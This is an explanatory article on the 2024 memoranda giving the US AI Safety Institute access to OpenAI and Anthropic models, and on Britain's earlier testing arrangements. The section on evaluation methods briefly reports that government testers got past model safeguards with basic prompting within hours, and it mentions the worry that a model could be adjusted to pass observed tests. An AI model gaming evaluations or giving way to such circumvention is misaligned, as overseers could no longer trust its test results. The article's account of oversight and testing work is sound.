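# The 2024 memoranda between the US AI Safety Institute and OpenAI and Anthropic: their terms and what became of them

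## The institutes, the companies and the kinds of agreement

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence. The memoranda were to give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. No public copy of either memorandum has turned up, so what is known of their terms comes from the announcement, the parties' later statements and the tests that followed.

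A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what the parties intend to do together, and it usually isn't legally enforceable. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought them to a mass audience in late 2022. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. In 2024 no American law required either company to give federal testers access to an unreleased model, so the government needed the company's consent.

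### Frontier models and how evaluators test them

The models in question are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called the term contested and used it for the cutting edge of the field at any given time. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in autumn 2023, instead required companies to report to the government on models whose training took 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times as many as the GPT-4 generation had needed. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AISI, did not want her own office to depend on that figure. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a July interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, she said that the institute cared about any model with a substantial jump in capabilities,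 and that some smaller models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were improving too.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. The British department added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail exam and sets no conditions for release. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US AISI, said in a podcast (Frazier, Knight and Patja, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*, 2025) that the institute concentrated on dangers to national security and public safety. In cybersecurity, that means measuring how far a model can help someone find and exploit flaws in software. In biology and chemistry, which Knight groups with radiological and nuclear threats, it means testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The last area she described was how well a model can help develop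 other AI models. This matters because, according to the British paper, AI systems able to build more powerful systems might bring very rapid advances.

Evaluation methods vary a good deal in how much work they require. Asking a model questions with known answers requires the least. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), in its published approach to evaluations, reported that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% across a series of language models between 2021 and 2023. Red-teaming takes more labour because experts must probe what a model can do and try to break its safeguards. An uplift study compares what people can achieve with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. For agents, which are systems that plan and use tools with little supervision, evaluators set longer tasks and see how far the system gets.

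Capability and safeguards need separate tests. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. When a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, the tester learns something about the refusal but very little about what the model knows. To test capability, testers may therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard (or "helpful-only") model, a version without some or all of the refusals and filters. To test the safeguards, they need the version that customers will get. When the British institute and the company Faculty AI tested the safeguards on models of the time, users got past them immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

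Pre-deployment access means letting an outside body test a model before the public can use it, while the developer can still retrain the model, add a filter or hold back the release. But the testers depend on the company, which decides when they can start, how long they have and which version they see. A government needs much less goodwill from the company to test a model that is already on the market. *Our fourth progress report* (AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how the British institute tested a group of publicly available models in April 2024. Later testing can also draw on usage data and incident reports, which do not exist before release. The British department expected to need these to study effects on society. But the harm may have begun by then, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can withdraw them.

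Knight warned against treating early tests of the bare model as a guarantee that it will be safe in later use, because much depends on who uses it and for what.

### Two institutes without enforcement powers

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AISI in a November press release, the same week as Biden's executive order. The order did not mention the institute directly, according to Knight, and the office only took shape the following February. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate. The office has since changed its name.

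The US AI Safety Institute began with little money. Congress provided $10 million in initial funding for fiscal year 2024, which four senators welcomed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That was well under one percent of the budget of its parent agency, NIST, which had about 3,400 staff and just over $1.6 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. The institute still attracted some notable people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The commerce secretary named him to the post in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion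 of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

The US AISI had testers but no compulsory powers. It could not license a model, fine a developer or block a release. Kelly called it "not a regulatory organization" and said it produced guidance and best practices. The executive order put one compulsory duty on developers, a reporting rule for very large models that would also require them to report the results of their own red-teaming. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for that rule and had not finished writing it at the end of July 2024.

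The British institute (UK AISI) has slightly older origins. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and turned into a permanent institute that November, at the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It too lacks enforcement powers. Its founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials.

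The AI Safety Institute hired quickly. In June 2023 the responsible department employed one AI researcher. In its third progress report, early in 2024, the institute said it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30.

The UK institute had nearly the same job as the American one but a far larger budget, though how much larger depends on what one counts. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives £100 million in public funding, around ten times the budget of the US AISI. But £100 million was also the government's initial investment in the taskforce, and if TIME's figure refers to that sum, it compares start-up funding with a single American appropriation. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly for CSIS, put the British budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, which is between six and seven times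 the American budget.

### What a government laboratory can sign with a company

A federal laboratory can work with a company under several kinds of agreement, which place different obligations on each side. The memorandum of understanding imposes the fewest obligations. NIST's *Agreement Authorities*, a table of the instruments the agency uses, describes it as covering joint work on fundamental research "under a non-binding agreement". The table lists state agencies and public universities as the partners for these memoranda and puts companies under other headings. NIST evidently did not think this prevented it from signing memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the mismatch is a reason not to infer too much about those memoranda from their name.

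The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* similarly tells the department's staff that some agencies use "memorandum of understanding", "memorandum of agreement" and "interagency agreement" for different kinds of transaction, but that there is "no legal difference between the terms". Every agreement, even one in which no money changes hands, must include, among other things, its purpose, the parties, the legal authority for the work, a duration, a termination provision and a way of resolving disputes. If the drafters of the memoranda followed this guidance, both texts have an end date and a procedure for ending the agreement early, but this can't be confirmed without the texts.

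A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is more formal than a memorandum of understanding. It is a contract under a federal statute between a government laboratory and an outside party, and it covers matters that a memorandum can omit. According to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), both sides usually contribute resources such as staff, equipment or facilities. The company may also contribute money, but NIST may not pay the company. Each party may own what its employees invent, and the company gets the first option to license inventions that NIST researchers make during the project. NIST may also protect the company's proprietary information and the results of the joint work from disclosure for up to five years. This protection is probably the most valuable provision for a developer about to show an unreleased model to a federal agency.

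Simpler agreements can provide part of this. A non-disclosure agreement covers the exchange of confidential information and little else. A research collaboration agreement, which NIST also offers to companies (*Collaborative Agreements*, 2023), lets both sides share materials and information under a simplified research plan. The outside party provides no funding and gets no option to license NIST's share of a joint invention.

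In a procurement contract, the government pays for a product or service, the supplier must deliver it on the agreed terms, and either side can bring a claim if the other defaults. An agency can make testing rights a condition of the purchase, but those rights cover only what it is buying.

### The promises of July 2023

A year before the memoranda, the companies had already made promises about testing that were looser than any of these agreements. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven firms: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, 2023). The text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), has eight points. The companies agreed to test their models and to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. They would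 protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The last two points concern research on harms to society and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

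The first point is the most relevant to the memoranda. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming" for all major public releases of new models within scope, "drawing on independent domain experts". They promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, models' use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias. Much of this overlaps with what the two institutes later set out to test.

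The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any model released by then, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release a model as good as GPT-4 without having to test it. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced model. This changed little for the leading company, but it extended the commitments to new flagship models from companies that were behind.

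Neither the companies nor the White House settled who the outside testers would be. The Associated Press reported the day the commitments were announced, in a story PBS ran as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some of them called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In the summer of 2024, when Allen remarked that the leading companies had asked the US government to test their systems independently, Kelly replied that this was part of their White House commitments and of those made through the G7 group of industrial countries. The July 2023 text hardly supports that. The companies agreed to "engage closely with governments" on standards and information-sharing, but they did not promise any government access to a model, and a company could have met its commitment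 to outside testing by hiring private specialists to attack its next system. By the time the institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic, 16 companies had made the voluntary commitments, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* identified the review of models by a government body as the way the memoranda went further.

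## Britain's informal arrangements, November 2023 to July 2024

The British government wanted access for its own testers, which the White House commitments left out. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME, each agreed to let British officials test their company's latest models before release. Sunak announced the deal at a London technology conference in June, saying the companies had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

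The two sides had negotiated that phrase but not what it meant in practice. The British first asked for the model weights. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and officials dropped the request once they realized they could run their tests through a chat interface. Officials also worried that a company could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of their questions. Geoffrey Irving, the UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can design advanced experiments with a harmless virus can do the same with a dangerous one.

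### The Bletchley Park statement

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, supported the summit's general declaration on the risks of AI. A smaller session on the second day dealt with testing, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records its outcome. The session brought together leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and from nine companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

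The document is an unsigned chair's statement, the host's summary of a meeting. In it, the participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models "developed within their countries".

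The statement does not use the word "access" or commit any company to giving a model to a government. A government could fulfil its role by ensuring that a private firm did the testing. The statement mentions the UK AISI only as Britain's own contribution, with the aim of having its evaluations ready for the models due in 2024.

Ministers described the outcome in much stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". A week later, the science department reported in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the institute to allow pre-deployment testing. The executives were more careful in the summit's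 closing press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was excited about the new institute and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned giving it a model.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, made the strongest claims. He told MPs on 8 November that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing of their next generation of models, and that anyone who read the statement would see that they had agreed to provide access (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The statement doesn't support this. But Clifford also acknowledged that it was "a non-binding agreement" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

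He also said the government was negotiating separate access agreements with the three leading labs, which he called "very complex documents" because of the commercial and security interests involved. No such agreement from this period has come to light. Sunak thought governments would probably need "binding requirements" eventually but preferred to move quickly without laws for now, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

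### The Politico report of April 2024

Five months later, four people close to the matter told Politico that neither OpenAI nor Meta, both about to release new models, had given the UK AISI access for pre-release testing. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a British test. According to a newsletter on the story from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, only London-based Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release. The model was probably Gemini Ultra. TIME reported in 2025 that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before launch and found no significant risks that were not already known.

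Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how the government might test models before release. "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," he said. Sources at other companies said testing could leak trade secrets and delay releases.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the companies' safety practices, doubted that the difficulty was technical. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), he accepted that giving evaluators deep access or close support might take real engineering work. But he could not see why it would be hard to share a model through an API, the interface other software uses to reach it, even if the company included a version without filters. He did consider leaks a real drawback, since early access can reveal release dates, product features and embarrassing examples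 of a model misbehaving.

Lack of time for testing may have been the bigger obstacle. Clifford had told MPs in November that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had no significant competitor with a similar chatbot. He expected very strong commercial pressure to release GPT-4's successor early.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected on different grounds. He told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US AISI. The Bletchley statement partly supports him, because it treats external evaluation as a matter for the government of the country where the developer builds the model. However, it also preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where people use the model, so it hardly rules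 out a British test of an American system. Nor did a relationship with the US AISI mean much testing in April 2024, when the institute had only just taken shape. Meta was not a party to either of the August memoranda.

### Did anyone break a promise?

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called Politico's findings "a strong signal that AI companies should not be trusted" to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that nobody could point to the commitment. One suspected the informal agreement was only the Bletchley session, whose statement was "devoid of specific commitments". Another thought the companies had probably made some kind of handshake agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating concrete written commitments. One of the newsletter's writers then revised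 its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

The accusation that companies broke a promise by releasing models without a British test is hard to support from the Bletchley statement. The companies joined in recognising that collaboration on testing was important, but the statement does not specify who would do the testing, on which version of a model or for how long.

The accusation is stronger when applied to the deal of June 2023, which concerned three particular companies and did mention access. But "early or priority access" is a loose phrase, and a company could argue that it had given priority access by letting British researchers use a released model on favourable terms. If TIME is right that the chief executives agreed specifically to access before release, Anthropic went against at least the spirit of the deal when it released Claude 3. OpenAI had not yet released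 its next model when Politico published. The accusation is weakest against Meta, which was not at the Downing Street meeting and could only have made its promise at Bletchley.

The best evidence that the companies made a real promise is that they didn't deny it afterwards. Ministers had announced the commitments in public and in Parliament, and when Politico asked about them, Clark and Clegg talked about difficulty and duplication without denying that any commitment existed. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a company has little reason to correct a friendly government's flattering announcement. Even Stein-Perlman wrote only, in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, that the labs' commitments to share models with the UK AISI before deployment "are unclear". OpenAI and Anthropic probably gave Sunak some assurance in 2023 that his testers would see models early,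 but neither they nor the government published terms precise enough for anyone to show a breach.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the route to Washington

On 20 June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed its previous best model, and announced that the UK AISI had tested it before release. It was apparently only the second model that any developer had submitted to the institute, "despite developer promises" (Hersey 2024, *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, for the news service MLex).

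Anthropic's safety policy did not require a full round of evaluations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the model had not crossed the policy's threshold of four times the "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods). Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the company tested the model anyway and found no risk of catastrophic harm. It also reports that the UK AISI tested "a near-final model" and that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, made an initial exploration of how well the model could act autonomously. The addendum does not include the UK AISI's results, but the institute told MLex that it would publish some of them at an unspecified date.

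Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, also said that the UK AISI had shared its results with the US AISI "as part of a Memorandum of Understanding". Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had signed this agreement between their governments on 1 April 2024. It was separate from the memoranda that the US institute signed with the companies in August. Donelan told Parliament that the agreement would help the institutes follow through on the commitments made at Bletchley (UK Parliament (2024)).

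According to *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary of the memorandum, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do technical research together, look into exchanging staff and carry out at least one joint test. That test was to be on "a publicly accessible model", so the memorandum did not itself give either institute access to anything unreleased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fall under another item, the sharing of information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts presumably meant that a developer's confidentiality terms could stop the British institute from passing results on. Anthropic announced the transfer itself, so it evidently had no objection.

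This partly met Clegg's complaint, because two governments could learn from one test of a company's model. But the Americans received findings about a model without access to the model itself, so they could not repeat a test or run their own. The two institutes first tested an unreleased model side by side in the autumn, when Anthropic gave both of them an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as NIST later reported.

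### How deep the access went

Anthropic did not disclose how long the British testers had, what tools they could use or whether they received a version without safeguards. On the day of the release, Stein-Perlman (2024) concluded in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the institute "only got maximally shallow access", reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. The addendum also described the techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as "internal research techniques", which suggested to him that outsiders did not have them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported letting external testing groups turn its safety filters down or off. Stein-Perlman worried that testers with shallow access would miss dangerous abilities that users would eventually find, because users have far more time and will have better methods later.

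Most of this is inferred from a lack of public statements, and Anthropic may have given the institute more than it announced. Still, the inference fits what British officials had been asking for. Clifford told MPs in November that governments needed, at a minimum, access to a model in the form the public would get, and that this was "what we are getting at the moment". For a chatbot that meant a chat interface, so a company would have met this minimum by giving the UK AISI the ordinary product a little early.

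It is harder to judge how much this weakened the tests. The institute's work on public models in the spring had shown that its staff were good at getting round safeguards, so refusals alone would not have stopped them from measuring what Claude could do. But a model trained to be harmless may hedge its answers even when it does respond, and Anthropic warned in its addendum that its own results might be too low for this reason. If the British had only the ordinary version, their results had the same weakness, and they had to manage without Anthropic's internal techniques.

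### The position in July 2024

In its fourth progress report, published in May, the UK AISI reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. By July, only two pre-release tests were known, one on a Google DeepMind model and one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Hersey, the institute did not receive Meta's Llama 3 before its release in April or OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release in May. OpenAI shared models after launch, but in September Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, could not establish whether the company had let the institute test any before release.

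The two tests showed that a developer could give government testers access to an unreleased model and still launch it. Clark had called this very difficult only two months before Anthropic did it. The public learned almost nothing about what the testers found or whether either company changed its model as a result. The institute also could not require either company to share its next model. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

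The Labour Party, which won the general election in July 2024, had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It had not brought a bill to Parliament by January 2025. The written terms Britain agreed with developers in 2025 were memoranda of understanding.

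## What the memoranda of August 2024 promised

On 22 July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI to let the American government test its next model before release. They sent twelve questions to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, after reports that OpenAI had neglected safety and restricted what departing staff could say (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). In the ninth, they asked whether OpenAI would make its "next foundation model" available to government agencies for "pre-deployment testing, review, analysis, and assessment". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. The senators cited Politico's story about the British institute in a footnote.

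Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He listed a partnership with the US AISI among the company's safety measures, according to VentureBeat's *Next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks by U.S. government*. Altman then wrote on the social network X that OpenAI and the institute were negotiating "early access to our next foundation model" and aimed to advance the science of evaluation together (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024)). He used the senators' name for the model but not their words for what officials would do with it. The arrangement he described was closer to a joint research project than to the "safety checks" in VentureBeat's headline, which a model could fail.

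On the day of Kwon's letter, Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AISI, said at CSIS that her office had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on tests. She therefore expected to start testing unreleased models in the coming months, and she agreed with her interviewer that this would happen before the end of the year. Kelly was probably counting the looser White House and G7 pledges, which she mentioned later in the interview. She can't have meant signed access agreements with all of the developers, because Altman's post shows that OpenAI was still negotiating. Only two companies had signed when the institute announced its agreements four weeks later.

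In the same week, OpenAI also endorsed a Senate bill to authorize the institute as a body that sets standards and guidelines for AI models, according to CDO Magazine's *OpenAI to Collaborate with US AI Safety Institute for Safety Testing* (2024).

### The announcement, phrase by phrase

The best evidence of the terms is NIST's announcement of 29 August, because NIST is the institute's parent agency and described both memoranda at the time. NIST updated the web page in February 2025, but FedScoop had quoted the main passage on access in the same words on 29 August, so that passage did not change.

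Only one sentence in the announcement describes anything the companies might have to do. In it, NIST wrote that each company's memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to major new models before and after release. The rest covers what the agreements "will enable", what the institute "plans" and how the work fits government policy.

NIST's announcement used the phrase "establishes the framework," which describes how the companies would share models if the parties went ahead. It did not say that OpenAI and Anthropic "will provide" their models, although several news organisations reported it that way. Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* said the companies "will give" the agency early access, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) said the institute "will receive" it, and FedScoop put "will"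 in front of NIST's own words. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, stayed closer to the original by writing that the memoranda allow access. Everyone expected the companies to use the arrangement, since it would be odd to negotiate it for weeks with no intention of sharing anything. But the announcement alone doesn't show that either company had to hand over a particular model.

The institute was "to receive access" to models, which leaves the company to decide whether to give it. NIST did not mention any right to demand a model, inspect the company's computers or keep a copy. The institute did not undertake to test every model it received, but NIST did refer to "evaluations under these agreements", so it expected to run some. No public source specifies the kind of access, which could range from a chat window to the model's weights.

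The plural in "major new models" suggests a continuing arrangement, whereas Altman had written at the start of August about a single model. "Major" presumably excludes small updates, but NIST didn't define it or say who decides what counts. The White House commitments of 2023 used a similar phrase, "major public releases", and included a rule about which models it covered. If the memoranda follow Kelly's view that capability matters more than size, a cheap model with surprising new skills would count as major, but a company could reasonably take the word to mean only its flagship models.

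NIST said the institute would have access to models "prior to and following their public release." Access before release was the main gain, because the institute could already test any public model as an ordinary customer. Access afterwards adds something only if it includes what customers don't get, such as a reduced-safeguard model or data on how people use the system, and NIST mentioned neither. Continued access would also let testers check whether the released model behaves like the one they saw earlier. The phrase assumes a public release, so it does not clearly cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

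**Joint research.** The agreements "will enable collaborative research" on how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and on methods to reduce those risks. This wording did not commit either side to a project, staff or money. Still, research takes up much of the announcement. It comes before testing in the title, and NIST described the evaluations themselves as a route to "exploratory research" across an unspecified "range of risk areas". The institute was only a few months into its work, so practising on unreleased systems would have been useful even if no test found anything alarming. The announcement also mentions reducing risks, while Altman's post was only about evaluation. That would allow government researchers to help the companies fix problems as well as report them.

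**Feedback.** NIST wrote that the US institute "plans to provide feedback" to both companies on potential safety improvements, "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". The memoranda may not include this plan, since NIST introduced it with "Additionally" after describing the agreements. NIST did not report any promise by the companies to consider the feedback, or to change a model or delay a release because of it. The British institute was not a party to the memoranda. To help with the feedback, it would need either its own access to the models or the American institute's results, which the companies might not let the Americans share. Still, the plan went further than the June exchange over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the two institutes now meant to advise the developers together.

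### What the companies said they had signed

The companies' statements are weaker evidence of the terms because they are short and promotional, and two of them are posts on X. They are better evidence of what each company was willing to say publicly that it would do.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had reached an agreement "for pre-release testing of our future models", according to the cybersecurity news site SC Media. Jack Clark of Anthropic looked forward to "doing a pre-deployment test on our next model". In a separate statement to reporters, he said the collaboration used the institute's expertise to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". Kwon told Axios that the institute had a critical role in defining American leadership in responsible AI. He hoped the joint work "offers a framework that the rest of the world can build on". He did not mention access in that statement.

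Taken literally, Altman's post covers all of OpenAI's future models, while Clark's covers one test of one model. Clark's statement to the press covers more models, but its timing is looser than Altman's "pre-release", because a company could let selected customers use a model for weeks before its "widespread deployment". Clark also linked the tests to Anthropic's "ability to identify and mitigate risks", which suggests that the company expected to use the results. Altman's post has nothing comparable. None of the three men mentioned access after release or the British role in feedback.

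These differences are poor evidence that the memoranda themselves differ. NIST described both with the same sentence, and the posts read like informal celebrations rather than summaries of a legal text. If the terms were identical, one of the two descriptions was imprecise, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Former staff of the institute can add something about how the work went, but less about the memoranda's wording. Christina Knight, for example, described in a 2025 podcast interview which dangers the institute concentrated on, but the memoranda may have allowed testing on other subjects too.

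In February 2024 both companies joined the institute's consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that helps to develop guidance on testing and risk. The August memoranda added a direct arrangement with each company for access to its models.

### The search for the text

Stephanie Haven, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley, wrote in September 2024 that the full agreement was not publicly available. Searches of the web and the press in December 2026 still found no released or leaked copy of either memorandum. In May 2026 a spokesperson said that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This suggests that there are newer versions, but no copies of those have been found either.

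The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records, although agencies may withhold some kinds of information. At least two groups have used it to ask about federal AI testing, but neither named the memoranda. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a legal group that campaigns for religious freedom and free speech, asked NIST for the institute's documents containing terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". The request covered documents up to 20 January 2025, including those from August 2024. It would have included a memorandum that discussed bias in AI models, but probably not one that discussed only weapons and cyberattacks. No copy of a memorandum has surfaced through this request.

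The second request concerned a different arrangement, a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished the framework, but it would not disclose the contents or the participating companies. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked several agencies for the text, the companies' names and the legal authority behind the framework. The group then sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all redacted. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

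That dispute suggests that anyone who requests the 2024 memoranda from NIST should expect resistance, though NIST could respond differently because they are older and came from another administration.

The Department of Energy (2024) has posted the text of a memorandum on AI that it signed with Commerce the same summer, which covers cooperation with NIST and the national laboratories. The two departments "intend to" cooperate and exchange information, and they leave participation in the institute's consortium to a separate agreement. The company memoranda may use similar language, since Commerce helped to write them too. But two government departments have no trade secrets to protect from each other, so their memorandum is only a rough guide to what OpenAI and Anthropic would have accepted.

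### Reception

The signatories were the most pleased with the memoranda. Kelly called the agreements "just the start" and an important milestone. Anthropic had supported this kind of work before, publicly calling in 2023 for another $15 million for NIST, according to SC Media. Outside the two companies, MeriTalk described the signing as a key step towards letting the government assess the latest models. Haven also thought it significant because it would give American officials a way to examine AI development in the public interest.

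When the memoranda were announced, California's legislature had just sent Governor Gavin Newsom SB 1047, a safety bill that carried penalties for violations. OpenAI had written to lawmakers with its concerns, and Anthropic had pushed for amendments. Altman added to his post that "for many reasons" it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* read this as a sly dig at the California bill, and pointed out that a voluntary memorandum carries no penalties. Altman didn't name the bill or list his reasons, but the reading is plausible given the timing and OpenAI's obvious interest in showing that a federal arrangement without penalties was already in place.

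Other critics thought the institute was already regulating. In its request to NIST, Alliance Defending Freedom described the subject as "the government's regulation of private AI models". It cited *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a 2024 report in which the House Judiciary Committee and a subcommittee accused the federal government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech. The complaint was about the institute and federal AI policy in general, not the memoranda.

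The idea that voluntary guidance can work like regulation has some merit. In July, Kelly agreed with her interviewer that a bank's technology chief might ask suppliers whether they followed the institute's recommendations, and she noted that the federal government might also buy AI systems. A developer that ignored the guidance could then lose sales. However, this argument applies much better to published guidance than to the memoranda, because customers cannot insist on compliance with terms that only the parties have seen. The charge of censorship is harder to assess because NIST did not name the risk areas for testing in August. Knight later described a programme concerned with national security and public safety.

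Haven came closest to calling the memoranda one more voluntary pledge. She raised the question in the title of her article and considered how much the companies would share, whether the institute had the expertise to judge it, what would follow a bad result, and whether the arrangement could work in practice. She was fairly hopeful about the sharing and the expertise. She found almost nothing on accountability, since NIST had not mentioned any enforcement, any consequence for ignoring results, or any definition of a finding that would require action. She was also cautious because the companies had made a similar pledge in Britain in 2023, with mixed results.

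Her criticism fits NIST's wording better than the charge of regulation does. If anything, she credited the companies with too much, because she wrote that they had "committed to sharing" their models, while NIST had mentioned only a framework for access. She also saw that much would depend on how the two sides worked together. If the companies only had to submit models, testing would barely disturb their development schedules but would be less thorough. Continuous discussion between developers and testers would produce better evaluations but take both sides more time and money.

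## What the memoranda left unspecified

Haven was judging a press release, as everyone outside the two companies and the government has had to do, so terms missing from public sources may still be in the unpublished text. Some very probably are. An end date and exit terms are standard in Commerce Department agreements, and neither company is likely to have shown a federal agency an unreleased product without written confidentiality terms. It is more plausible that the parties never wrote down what should follow a bad test result, since the institute had no power to impose anything.

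### Which models, and how early

NIST did not define "major new models". A definition could rest on computing power, capability or the company's own product line. With a computing threshold, both sides would know before training ends whether a model will count. Capability, Kelly's preference, is closer to what matters, but nobody can measure it until the model exists and has been tested, and the company's own staff are the first who can test it. Under a capability rule, the institute would therefore have to wait for the company to tell it that a model was worth testing, unless the memoranda also require the companies to give notice of new models. No public source mentions such a requirement. Under a definition based on the product line, a major model would be whatever the company launches as one.

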